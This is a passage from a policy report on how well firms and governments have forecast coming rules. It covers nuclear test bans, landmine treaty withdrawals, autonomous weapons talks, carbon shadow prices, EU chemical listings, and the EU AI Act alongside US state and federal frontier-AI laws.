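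France suspended nuclear testing in 1992, and negotiations on a worldwide ban began in Geneva two years later. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of up to eight tests, to finish by May 1996. France carried out six in French Polynesia between September 1995 and January 1996, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. China continued testing during the talks and stopped in July 1996.

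France behaved partly like the truck operators who bought early to stay under the old rule, but it also used the tests to prepare for the ban. It wanted to validate a new submarine warhead and collect data for computer simulations that could replace explosions. With those results, it could comply with the treaty at less risk to its arsenal.

This may help explain why France accepted a strict rule. Its negotiators had earlier wanted to allow small nuclear explosions, but in August 1995, before the first test of the series, France backed a ban on explosions of any size. But the tests still set off riots in Tahiti, protests across the Pacific and boycotts of French goods.

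France ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1998 and dismantled its test site. The treaty has still not entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Yet only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests in the 25 years after states signed it. Someone who wrongly forecast in 1995 that a test ban would soon become binding law would still have been largely right about how governments would behave.

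### When states leave a treaty

Countries can also abandon a rule after it has taken effect. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention on cluster munitions. In June Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and they left in December. Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer and left early in 2026. All five border Russia and cited the military threat after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

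Finland joined the mine treaty only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. It was complying with a binding rule rather than anticipating one, but its case shows the risk of taking an irreversible step when the rule later weakens. A country that had stopped buying mines but kept its stocks could have changed course more easily. However, the treaty did not allow countries to keep those stocks, and the mines would have endangered civilians if anyone had used them.

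Few forecasters in 2012 would have had reason to expect these withdrawals, because most countries had joined the mine treaty and governments rarely admitted to using mines. Since then, five governments have changed their view of how likely they are to be invaded, while the harm that mines do to civilians has stayed the same.

Arms makers may get little warning when a state leaves the mine treaty. A state can leave six months after giving notice, unless it is then at war, in which case it must wait until the war ends. More than 150 countries remain members, so the withdrawals don't amount to a general collapse. But a reviewer who considers future law should ask whether a rule might weaken, as well as tighten, during a weapon's service life. The British and Norwegian instructions allow both questions.

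### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement. Boothby argued in 2016 that existing law ruled out the most independent kind, which would seek out targets and decide whether and how to attack them. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians. Boothby knew of no machine that could make the judgements this requires, so such a weapon should fail its legal review. Boothby doubted that an explicit ban would add anything and thought governments should focus on carrying out reviews properly.

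This argument depends on the limits of the technology, so it weakens as machines improve. McClelland suggested in 2003 that a weapon with several sensors might distinguish military targets well enough to be lawful, especially if an operator could watch it remotely and switch it off. A rule requiring human control would still restrict a machine that passed every test of accuracy. The choice between applying current law and writing new law therefore depends partly on whether the objection is to machines making mistakes or to machines deciding whom to kill.

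States took up that choice in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Partway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing binding rules within a short period, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026).

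Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Governments agreed instead to elaborate an instrument by 2028, which they could still adopt as a binding protocol if no country objected. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement".

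A defence ministry ordering a drone now knows when the talks are due to end, but it has no text and no assurance that the text will bind anyone. It can still consider what the proposals have in common. Since 2021, the ICRC has argued for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limits on where and for how long other types may operate, with a human able to intervene. A manufacturer could include a remote off switch, a limit on where the drone can operate, and a setting that requires an operator to approve each attack.

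These features resemble the "prepare" choice in the worked example, because they would make it cheaper to meet several possible rules. They are also useful to a commander who wants to avoid hitting the wrong target. But if the customer can turn off the approval setting, the manufacturer has made a future rule as easy to ignore as to follow. A reviewer would need to know which setting the armed forces intend to use.

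Armed forces are acting before the talks on autonomous weapons finish. According to ABC News, activists say drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. A US Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The United Kingdom has told the UN it will adapt its weapon reviews to recent advances in weapons technology.

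Campaigners want rules before autonomous weapons become too common to regulate easily, and earlier bans give them some reason for concern. Governments gave up blinding lasers before armies depended on them, but countries with large stocks of cluster munitions sought exceptions or stayed out of the convention banning them.

An AI company that supplies armed forces can also set its own limits. Anthropic and the US defence department openly clashed over such limits in early 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. In February, Anthropic said publicly that it would not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

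On weapons, the company said it refused because current models were not reliable enough. That reason is closer to Boothby's argument than to a prediction that states will agree a treaty, so the refusal was not clearly anticipatory compliance, although it resembles a rule many governments want. A supplier that adopted such a limit because it expected a treaty would face the same difficulty with this customer, whose government opposed binding rules in Geneva.

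## How accurately have people forecast which rules would come?

Outsiders cannot check the forecasts in confidential weapon reviews, but better records exist in three other fields. Records of US federal regulation give a base rate for agency rules. Those on carbon prices cover two decades of predictions about a law that never passed, and those on hazardous chemicals include a list of several hundred chemicals that can be compared with what officials later did.

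### How often federal proposals become rules

A forecaster who knows only that an agency has proposed a rule can start from the base rate, the share of similar proposals that succeeded in the past. Chang and colleagues found that about two thirds of the proposals US federal agencies had settled by spring 2023 were successful. In another 3%, the agency finished part of the proposal and dropped the rest.

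Successful proposals took 21 months on average, but half took a year or less and a few took decades. A firm that plans around the average will therefore usually see the rule come earlier than planned, and occasionally much later. Agencies also put about a quarter of all proposals on hold for at least a year.

A proposed rule's chance of passing depends on its subject. Chang and colleagues' estimates range from 34% to 78% across 100 topics, with fishing rules the most likely to pass and rules on drug labelling and telecommunications among the least likely. A drug company that relied on the overall two-thirds figure would overestimate the chance that a proposed labelling rule passes. The count also includes plans at a very early stage, since agencies had published no draft for nearly half of the proposals pending in a typical quarter.

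None of this applies to bills in Congress, where only a few in a hundred become law. Before using a base rate, a forecaster has to decide which group a rule belongs to, and that choice can affect the forecast more than anything else known about the rule.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

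Suppose a forecaster gives every federal proposal a two-thirds chance of success. Each success adds (1 − 2/3)² = 0.11 to the forecaster's total, and each failure adds (0 − 2/3)² = 0.44. With two successes for every failure, the average score is 0.22. An expert on regulation has to score below 0.22 to show any knowledge beyond the base rate.

Accuracy scores can mislead when the event is rare. If 3 bills in 100 pass, someone who predicts that every bill will fail is right 97% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.03, but has missed every new law. These predictions would not help a company prepare for new laws.

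Scoring forecasters also requires many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and a single event can't show that.

### Did companies respond to the likelier proposals?

Companies rarely publish probabilities, but their spending gives some idea of what they expect. Chang and colleagues measured how many pending proposals mattered to each company. Their software sorted the proposals into 100 topics by which words tend to appear together, then sorted transcripts of companies' calls with investors the same way. To find a company's exposure, they multiplied the share of its call spent on each topic by the number of pending proposals on that topic, and added up the results. If a bank spends 30% of a call on a topic with 40 pending proposals and 70% on a topic with 20, its exposure is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 20 = 26.

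When exposure rose by one standard deviation, a company's selling and administrative costs rose by 0.10% of its total assets and its production costs by 0.31%. Capital investment, usually 2% to 3% of assets, fell by about 0.09% of assets. Costs rose more at small companies than at large ones, perhaps because a large compliance department can handle a few extra proposals. Companies bore these costs before anyone knew which proposals would pass, so they spent some of the money on rules that were never adopted.

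They seem to have distinguished likely proposals from unlikely ones. Exposure to proposals with above-median odds raised costs more than twice as much as exposure to proposals overall, while exposure to the rest had almost no measurable effect.

However, Chang and colleagues calculated those odds partly from the outcomes. They grouped proposals by agency, year and importance, so a proposal counts as likely to pass if most of its group eventually did. No company could have known those odds at the time. The result suggests that companies have a rough idea of which agencies tend to pass the rules they propose, which is useful but much less precise than predicting individual rules.

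### Shadow prices for carbon

A utility choosing between a coal plant and a gas plant in 2007 expected to run the plant for decades, during which Congress might tax carbon dioxide, or cap emissions and make companies hold permits. Many utilities therefore planned with a shadow price, which means they added a cost for carbon dioxide to their estimates as if the expected tax or cap already existed. This could change which option looked cheapest.

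Barbose, Wiser and colleagues estimate in *Managing Carbon Regulatory Risk in Utility Resource Planning* that a carbon price of $6 a ton would add about $6 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from a conventional coal plant and $3 from an efficient gas plant. At $44 a ton, it would add about $41 for coal and $18 for gas.

Suppose, using invented figures, that coal power costs $40 a megawatt-hour and gas power $50 before any carbon price. A carbon price of $6 a ton raises those costs to $46 for coal and $53 for gas, so coal is still cheaper. At $44 a ton, gas is cheaper, at $68 compared with $81 for coal. The two cost the same at about $19 a ton, so the utility needs to judge only whether the carbon price will average more than that over the plant's life.

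Puget Sound Energy, a utility in Washington state, used a similar method with probabilities. Its planners calculated how likely a high carbon price would have to be for their two best plans to cost the same on average, then judged whether the real chance was higher or lower. This lets a regulator see and dispute the planners' guess about politics, but it does not show how much the utility would lose if the guess were wrong.

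### What utilities expected in 2007

Barbose and colleagues cite a 2007 poll of about 100 senior executives in the US electricity industry. About half expected Congress to pass climate legislation by 2009, and more than 90% expected it by 2014.

Many utilities planned accordingly. Barbose and colleagues read the long-term plans of 15 utilities that together sold about 60% of the electricity in the western states. Eleven included a carbon price in their base case, the assumptions that planners treat as most likely. Averaged over 2010 to 2030, these prices ranged from $4 to $20 a ton. Barbose and colleagues thought many of them might be too low, because they were near the bottom of the range of about $6 to $44 implied by government analyses of three climate proposals drafted between 2003 and 2007.

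The House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. By 2014 Congress had passed no law that taxed or capped carbon dioxide from power plants, and it has passed none since. The most accurate forecasts came from the utilities that assumed the lowest carbon prices and the four that assumed no carbon price in their base case.

The poll may make the executives look like worse forecasters than they were. Someone who thought a law was 60% likely would have answered that it was coming, so a 90% majority does not mean that anyone gave the law a 90% chance. The executives were also all predicting the same event from much the same news, so their wrong answers are closer to one failed forecast than to many independent ones.

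The utilities' prices are not pure forecasts either. California's regulator told utilities to use $8 a ton from 2004, rising by 5% a year, and Oregon's told them to test prices from $0 to $40. If a utility followed these instructions, its prices are weak evidence of what it expected.

### Synapse's forecasts from 2012 to 2016

Synapse Energy Economics, a consultancy, published carbon price forecasts for utilities to use in their plans. In *2012 Carbon Dioxide Price Forecast*, Wilson, Luckow and colleagues (2012) thought Congress would probably pass a law by 2017 to cap emissions, and that the law would take effect around 2020.

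By March 2015 Republicans controlled Congress, and Synapse no longer expected it to act soon. Luckow, Stanton and colleagues (2015) still called federal climate action "extremely likely" in *2015 Carbon Dioxide Price Forecast*, because the EPA had proposed the Clean Power Plan. The plan would not have set a carbon price, so they estimated an "effective" price, the tax that would have cut emissions by the same amount.

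A year later, Luckow, Stanton and colleagues moved the expected start of carbon pricing to 2022 in *Spring 2016 National Carbon Dioxide Price Forecast* (2016). The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan on 9 February 2016, shortly after they first published the forecast. They reissued it in March with the same prices, explaining that many states were still preparing for the plan.

| Forecast | Expected start | First-year price per ton (low, middle, high) | Middle price for 2030 |
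|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | 2020 | $15, $20, $30 | $42.50 |
| Luckow and colleagues, 2015 | 2020 | $15, $20, $25 | $35 |
| Luckow and colleagues, 2016 | 2022 | $15, $20, $25 | $26 |

Both start dates passed without a federal carbon price, so the actual price was zero, below the lowest case in every row. The low and high cases covered how strict a federal policy would be but left out the possibility that none would take effect, so they did not cover the full range of plausible outcomes. A planner who accepted the middle price but gave the policy an even chance of taking effect would have used $10 for the first year rather than $20.

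Wilson and colleagues argued that zero was not a reasonable estimate of the long-run carbon price, and they may still be right about a later decade. But a power plant that opened in 2020 in a state without its own carbon market has so far paid nothing for its carbon emissions.

Agreement among forecasters was weaker evidence of what Congress would do than it seemed, because they may have borrowed from each other. Wilson and colleagues noted that their prices lay in the middle of the range that utilities used, but they had consulted the utilities' prices when setting their own, and they published the results for utilities to use.

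Carbon prices became more common in utility plans during these years. Luckow and colleagues' 2016 review found them in none of 15 plans from 2003 to 2007, 23 of 56 from 2008 to 2011, and 66 of 115 from 2012 to 2015. The first figure looks inconsistent with Barbose and colleagues' 11 out of 15, but the samples differ, and regulators in several of the western states required utilities to consider carbon costs.

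In the near term, some of the rules utilities expected from Congress came from the states instead. California's cap on emissions began to apply to companies in January 2013, and a group of northeastern states had already capped emissions from power plants. Seven western states had set targets for cutting emissions by the time Barbose and colleagues wrote, but none of the 15 utilities based a carbon price on those targets.

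### Dropping the assumption in 2026

Utilities have since had to abandon another forecast. Chemnick (2026) reports in *Power companies are still planning for climate regulation. Sort of* that their 2023 and 2024 plans treated it as nearly certain that new EPA standards would force them to close coal plants by 2032 or refit them. The EPA issued the standards in 2024, but after Donald Trump won re-election, nearly all utilities dropped their plans to comply. By June 2026 the White House was reviewing a final repeal.

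Most utilities now leave climate regulation out of their base case, and often out of their alternative scenarios too. Entergy's subsidiary in Louisiana plans to end its 15-year practice of including a carbon price.

Planners who leave carbon regulation out of every scenario risk underestimating it, because a gas plant built now may operate through several presidencies. Duke Energy's Kentucky subsidiary is considering a scenario in which the EPA issues a new rule in 2030, forcing coal plants to close and gas plants to capture their carbon by 2037. Jeff Holmstead, a former EPA official who now represents utilities, told Chemnick that the industry does not expect any future EPA to threaten the reliability or affordability of electricity. That is a reasonable argument against expecting a very strict rule, but a weaker one against expecting a moderate carbon price.

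Utilities may also have too little reason to forecast well. Once a state regulator approves a plant, customers usually pay most of its cost, even if a later rule makes the plant uneconomic. Jon Rea, who tracks utility plans at the energy research group RMI, told Chemnick that how utilities account for regulation in those plans may reflect state requirements more than the companies' own expectations.

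### What the carbon planning achieved

Shadow prices changed some decisions. Public Service Company of Colorado chose to retire an old coal plant after comparing the options of refurbishing it and replacing it with a gas plant. Barbose and colleagues report that potential carbon costs were the deciding factor. No federal carbon price followed, so the utility may have paid more than it needed to, although people near the plant were spared its pollution.

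In many other plans, the carbon price made little visible difference. Eleven utilities tested their options against several carbon prices, but six did not mention the results when explaining their final choice. Five utilities in inland states still chose new coal plants. None of the seven serving California, Oregon or Washington did, but California and Washington had already passed standards that effectively prohibited new conventional coal plants, so those utilities were complying with existing law rather than forecasting.

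PacifiCorp, which serves six western states, benefited more from the exercise. Its planners ran their model with a range of carbon prices and found that it selected certain resources at every price, so they could commit to those without knowing what Congress would do. The electronics makers' decision to stop using solvents was similar, because it served them well under rules nobody had predicted.

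Kruger writes in *Hedging an Uncertain Future* that power companies also use internal carbon prices to prepare for new markets and respond to customers. He argues that the prices become harder to estimate but no less important when politics turns against climate policy. That makes sense if a company uses them to find plans that work across many outcomes, but a company that adds $20 a ton to its most likely case is relying on the forecast.

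### The SIN List of hazardous chemicals

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, has a Candidate List of "substances of very high concern", including chemicals that cause cancer and those that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Companies can still use a listed substance but must tell customers about its risks. Officials can later move it to an Authorisation List, after which companies need permission to use it.

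In 2008, before the Candidate List had any entries, the non-governmental organisation ChemSec published its SIN ("Substitute It Now") List to show which substances the law could be expected to cover, according to *Updates*, ChemSec's history of the list. In November 2017, ChemSec said it had named 94% of the substances on the Candidate List well before officials did, the Food Packaging Forum reported. The SIN List then had 912 entries and the Candidate List 174.

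Two measures are useful for scoring a list like this:

- **Recall** is the share of official listings that the forecaster named first. ChemSec's figure is 94%, or about 164 of the 174.
- **Precision** is the share of the forecaster's entries that officials went on to list. Here it is about 164 out of 912, or 18%.

A company that avoided everything on the SIN List would seldom have been surprised by a new official listing, but it would have given up five or six substances for every one that officials had listed by then. A forecaster can always raise recall by naming more substances, but that doesn't necessarily make the forecast more useful. For example, a list of every chemical on sale would include every future listing without helping a company decide which chemicals to avoid.

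The 18% is a rough figure, partly because the two lists group related chemicals differently. The Candidate List can have one entry for a family of chemicals, while ChemSec often lists each member separately. Some official listings therefore match several SIN entries, so the true precision is probably higher.

Precision also depends on what counts as success. The European Chemicals Agency, or ECHA, checked the SIN List against all its own work in ECHA's *Analysis of the SIN LIST* (2017). It sorted the nearly 900 substances as follows:

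| Status in spring 2017 | Number of substances |
|---|---|
| Already regulated, or in the process | More than 270 |
| Under scrutiny by officials | About 280 |
| Low priority for now | About 240 |
| No further action for now | Fewer than 80 |

Counting every substance in the first row as a success raises precision to about 30%. Adding the second row raises it to about 61%, but scrutiny often does not lead to new rules. Officials had already examined about 40 of the low-priority substances and decided that these needed no further rules for now. Most of the other low-priority substances had no active registration for sale in the EU, so officials had little reason to restrict them.

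In the earlier worked example, building a safeguard early beat waiting only if the rule had more than a 20% chance of arriving in the form the firm guessed. With the same costs, a manufacturer should keep using a typical SIN substance if the chance is 18% and replace it if the chance is 30%. The manufacturer could get a better estimate than either figure by checking whether officials had begun work on that particular substance. Replacing it would also protect workers and customers, whether or not officials restricted it.

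### Was ChemSec forecasting?

ECHA called the SIN List a valuable tool for industry to predict what authorities will do, and it consults the list when deciding which chemicals to examine. ChemSec may therefore have helped cause some of the listings it predicted, much as DuPont strengthened the case for a CFC phase-out by conceding that substitutes were feasible. This possibility matters when judging ChemSec's foresight, though it need not matter to a manufacturer using the list.

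ChemSec also knew the legal test, and it judges chemicals mainly by the criteria that REACH sets for officials. Its first list included chemicals that the EU had already classified as causing cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, and such chemicals meet the criteria automatically. In those cases ChemSec was predicting a second official step from the first, under a law that already existed. That is easier than predicting whether Congress will pass a law.

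ChemSec added some substances to its list after the official decision. When it added 50 in February 2017, officials had put 30 of them on the Candidate List the month before. All ten additions in April 2026 followed official classifications. These entries keep the list useful as a reference, but a fair score of ChemSec's forecasts would leave them out. ECHA's count of more than 270 regulated substances does not separate the chemicals ChemSec named first from those it added later, so the 30% figure may overstate how well ChemSec predicted regulation.

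The list also has no dates, so if officials have not restricted a substance after ten years, ChemSec can say that they have not got to it yet. A utility's forecast that there will be a carbon price in 2020, by contrast, can be proved wrong that year.

The missing dates matter because officials have listed substances slowly. Coria (2019), in *Political Economy of Listing of Substances of Very High Concern*, cites a 2006 European Commission estimate that about 1,500 substances would qualify. By February 2019 officials had listed 197, 23 more than in November 2017. At that pace, listing the remaining 1,300 would take about 70 years.

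Politics affects which substances come first. Coria found that countries mainly propose substances when they expect little opposition from other countries or from their own industries. Targets can also speed up proposals. The EU wanted 136 substances on the list by the end of 2012, and ECHA prepared 42 proposals that year, up from 11 the year before. A manufacturer could not have predicted that sudden increase from a chemical's toxicity or the wording of REACH.

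### Which features of a rule are easiest to predict

The subject of a rule is its easiest feature to predict when a law already sets out the criteria and an agency must apply them. For example, a chemist can test whether a substance persists in the environment and compare the result with the criteria in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Chemists can therefore draw up a good list of candidates for regulation, though most may wait years for a decision.

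Whether a rule will come depends heavily on how many people still have to agree. An EU country can propose a substance for the Candidate List, and a committee then decides. A US carbon price needed the House, the Senate and the president to agree at the same time. Federal agency proposals fall in between, and two thirds of them succeed. Opponents can still block a finished rule in court, as they did with the Clean Power Plan.

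The timing of rules is harder to forecast. The executives' forecasts for a climate law ran from 2009 to 2014, and Synapse first expected a carbon price to start in 2020, then in 2022. Each new date looked reasonable at the time, but the delays should have made forecasters less confident in any date. Agency proposals show the same pattern, since those that are eventually withdrawn stay pending about twice as long as those that succeed.

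How strict a rule will be may be even harder to forecast. Synapse cut its mid-case forecast of the 2030 carbon price by more than a third between 2012 and 2016, although it still expected federal action. US regulators first estimated that the last part of Basel III would raise capital requirements by 16%, then that it would lower them slightly. Carmakers lost billions partly because emission rules turned out weaker than they had planned for. In all these cases, people knew the general subject of the rule years before they knew what it would require.

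Forecasters also have to predict how long a rule will last. The utilities that prepared for the EPA's 2024 standards correctly expected the agency to issue them, but the government changed before the main requirements took effect. When the main parties disagree about a rule, predicting whether it will be in force after the next election depends partly on predicting who will win.

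## How well could AI regulation have been forecast?

Utilities and chemical makers could usually predict the subject of a coming rule long before they could predict when it would take effect or how strict it would be. AI law is newer, but since 2021 lawmakers in Europe and the United States have drafted, vetoed and postponed enough of it to check whether the same is true for AI.

### The EU's AI Act

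The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already classed software for hiring, education, credit and policing as high-risk, and it gave companies two years to prepare once the law entered into force. The final Act of 2024 kept both features. A company selling software that sorts job applications could therefore have known in 2021 roughly what the EU would regulate.

A developer of general-purpose models could not have forecast its duties under the EU AI Act from the 2021 draft, which had no separate rules for those models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, EU lawmakers hurried to add such rules in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS. National governments were reluctant to put any duties on frontier developers, but the final Act required those developers to evaluate their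 models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, and provide cybersecurity.

These late additions began to apply in August 2025, a year before the original date for the high-risk rules, which had been in the draft from the start. But Stieffatre, writing for the news service Agence Europe, reported that models already on the market had until 2027 to comply and that the Commission could not impose penalties until August 2026. A forecast that the duties would "bind in 2025" could therefore be right or wrong depending on which of these dates the forecaster meant.

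The high-risk rules then slipped. The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates:

| Duty | Date under the 2024 Act | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
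| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The high-risk duties were delayed because standards and authorities were late, but a company hardly needs a technical standard to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot. A forecaster in 2025 could have learned a good deal about which dates would hold by checking which duties still lacked their supporting documents.

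Even so, companies had little time to act on the answer. The amendment entered into force only six days before the original deadline, although the provisional deal in May had made the delay very likely. The lawyer Liguori had expected final adoption only by the end of 2026, with gradual implementation from 2027. On that timetable, the delay would have come too late to stop the old duties from starting in August. Unlike forecasters of carbon prices, who kept expecting rules too soon, Liguori expected this one too late, perhaps because EU lawmakers rarely face a deadline set by their own earlier law.

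The European Commission's proposal for the amendment was a useful but imperfect guide to the final text, which gave companies less relief than proposed. The Commission wanted to give existing systems until February 2027 to mark AI-generated content, but lawmakers allowed only until December 2026. The Commission also wanted to end a duty to register systems whose makers judge them exempt from the high-risk rules. Cooley notes that Parliament and the Council kept the duty and only simplified the procedure.

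Some changes affected rules that already applied. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council weakened this to a duty to take measures that support such understanding, partly because the original rule burdened small firms. The list of banned practices grew from four in the 2021 draft to eight in the 2024 Act, and the European Commission now lists nine. Because the 2026 amendment relaxed some duties and tightened others, a forecaster who expected EU law to move in only one direction would have been partly wrong.

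### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have considered the bill too burdensome at the time.

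Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Kiowa County Press, he objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and said small models could be just as dangerous. He also commissioned a study from outside experts. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) favoured transparency, evaluations by independent experts and whistleblower protection. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator, which took effect as planned on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026).

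A developer who had treated the vetoed bill as a forecast of California's eventual law, SB 53, would have been right about four of the bill's seven main features: the 10^26 threshold, a written safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection. SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement, the duties on computing providers and the compulsory audits. The forecast's precision would have been 57%, though that figure depends on how one divides the bill into features. SB 53 also changed two of the four. It gave developers 15 days rather than 72 hours to report most incidents, and it replaced the test of training cost with a test of $500 million in annual revenue.

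The direction of AI regulation was visible before any of the new laws passed. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills were moving away from liability and towards transparency, and named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill as the three most significant. The first two became law within six months, while Michigan's was still far from approval in mid-2026. Carnegie read the politics well but gave no probabilities, so its analysis can't be given a Brier score.

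The details were still changing that summer. California's legislators added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed them before the final vote. New York's legislators also dropped audits, along with whistleblower protections and a duty not to release models that posed too great a risk. CSIS suggests that once California had settled on a less controversial text, other states quickly moved towards it as a benchmark.

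Unlike these two states, Illinois later kept its audit requirement. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. A forecaster who had seen only the first two states might have wrongly concluded that industry opposition always removes audits.

Of the six state bills that CSIS compared, three had become law by December 2026, Newsom had vetoed one, and two had not passed when CSIS finished its analysis in June. A success rate of half would be far too optimistic for state AI bills in general, because states have introduced hundreds and CSIS chose prominent ones.

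Unlike these states, Colorado regulated high-risk uses of AI, much as the EU does. Its governor signed the law in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature delayed the start to the end of June 2026. By October 2026 the law had become the test case in a court fight between the states and the federal government, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

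Colorado's and the EU's broad laws on high-risk uses both missed their start dates, while the duties on frontier models in the EU and California began on time. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but differences in the companies covered could plausibly explain this. The frontier laws mostly require a handful of large companies to publish and follow safety documents like those they already write. The high-risk laws apply to thousands of businesses that have never written such documents, and many of them had reason to ask for more time.

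### Washington's attempts to override the states

A developer could also have ignored the state laws because it expected Congress to override them. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year pause on state AI laws in a budget bill, then shortened it to five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Later that year Republican leaders tried to attach similar language to a defence bill but gave up, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said both sides were "kind of dug in".

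President Trump then ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would preempt them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June. It would block only state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, and only for three years.

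Support from the president and the party that controlled Congress made preemption look more likely than it was. A developer that counted on it and did not prepare to comply with SB 53 would have been breaking California law from January 1, 2026. But each later preemption proposal has been narrower, so the earlier failures are weaker evidence that the next one will fail.

The federal government's policy on frontier models was even harder to predict. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order under which future models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Anyone who took his statement as a forecast would have expected compulsory government testing.

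Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, was voluntary for AI developers. Officials are to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

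The order does not define "covered frontier model," its most important term (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and agencies had until 1 August to set the threshold. The benchmark is also classified, so a developer would have needed the government's cooperation to test a model against it in advance.

Ten days after the order, the government used its existing export control powers to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This did not legally conflict with the order, because Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section. But a developer that had read the order as a promise not to interfere with releases would have been surprised. Forecasts based on bills and proposals miss this kind of rule, which can take effect overnight without a vote or comment period.

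### How many models do the laws cover?

A developer that expects a compute threshold also needs to know which models will cross it. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's stricter tier, which starts at 10^25, covered about eighteen models, about six times as many as California's threshold of 10^26.

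CSIS concludes from these figures that California's law would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too few, since Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, also name Google and Anthropic among the companies that the California and EU rules govern. Epoch's figures are outside estimates, so a model may be missing because nobody outside the company knows how much computation went into it.

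This makes it difficult to score forecasts of the number of covered models. Two forecasters could agree exactly about the growth of computing power and still disagree about how many models Epoch could list. Officials can also change which models are covered. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk, which brings it into the strictest tier. Under the June draft in Congress, a federal official would recommend every year whether to update key definitions, and California's law has a similar provision.

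Definitions can also outlast the rules that introduced them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, and Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Most of the state bills adopted the same number anyway. A developer that had built a system to track its training runs against the order would still have found the system useful after the order ended.

### Did the laws become more alike?

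The table compares the enacted state laws with the EU's Code of Practice and the June draft of the Great American AI Act. It draws on CSIS, the Future of Privacy Forum, and Kodama and Chen.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | None |
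| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, or designated | Above 10^26 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Required, summary may be published | Published |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours or 15 days (accounts differ) | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days |
| Named dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes by AI, loss of control | As California | As California | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Close to the state laws |
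| Outside audits or evaluations | Optional | Optional | Audit every year | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Audit every six months |

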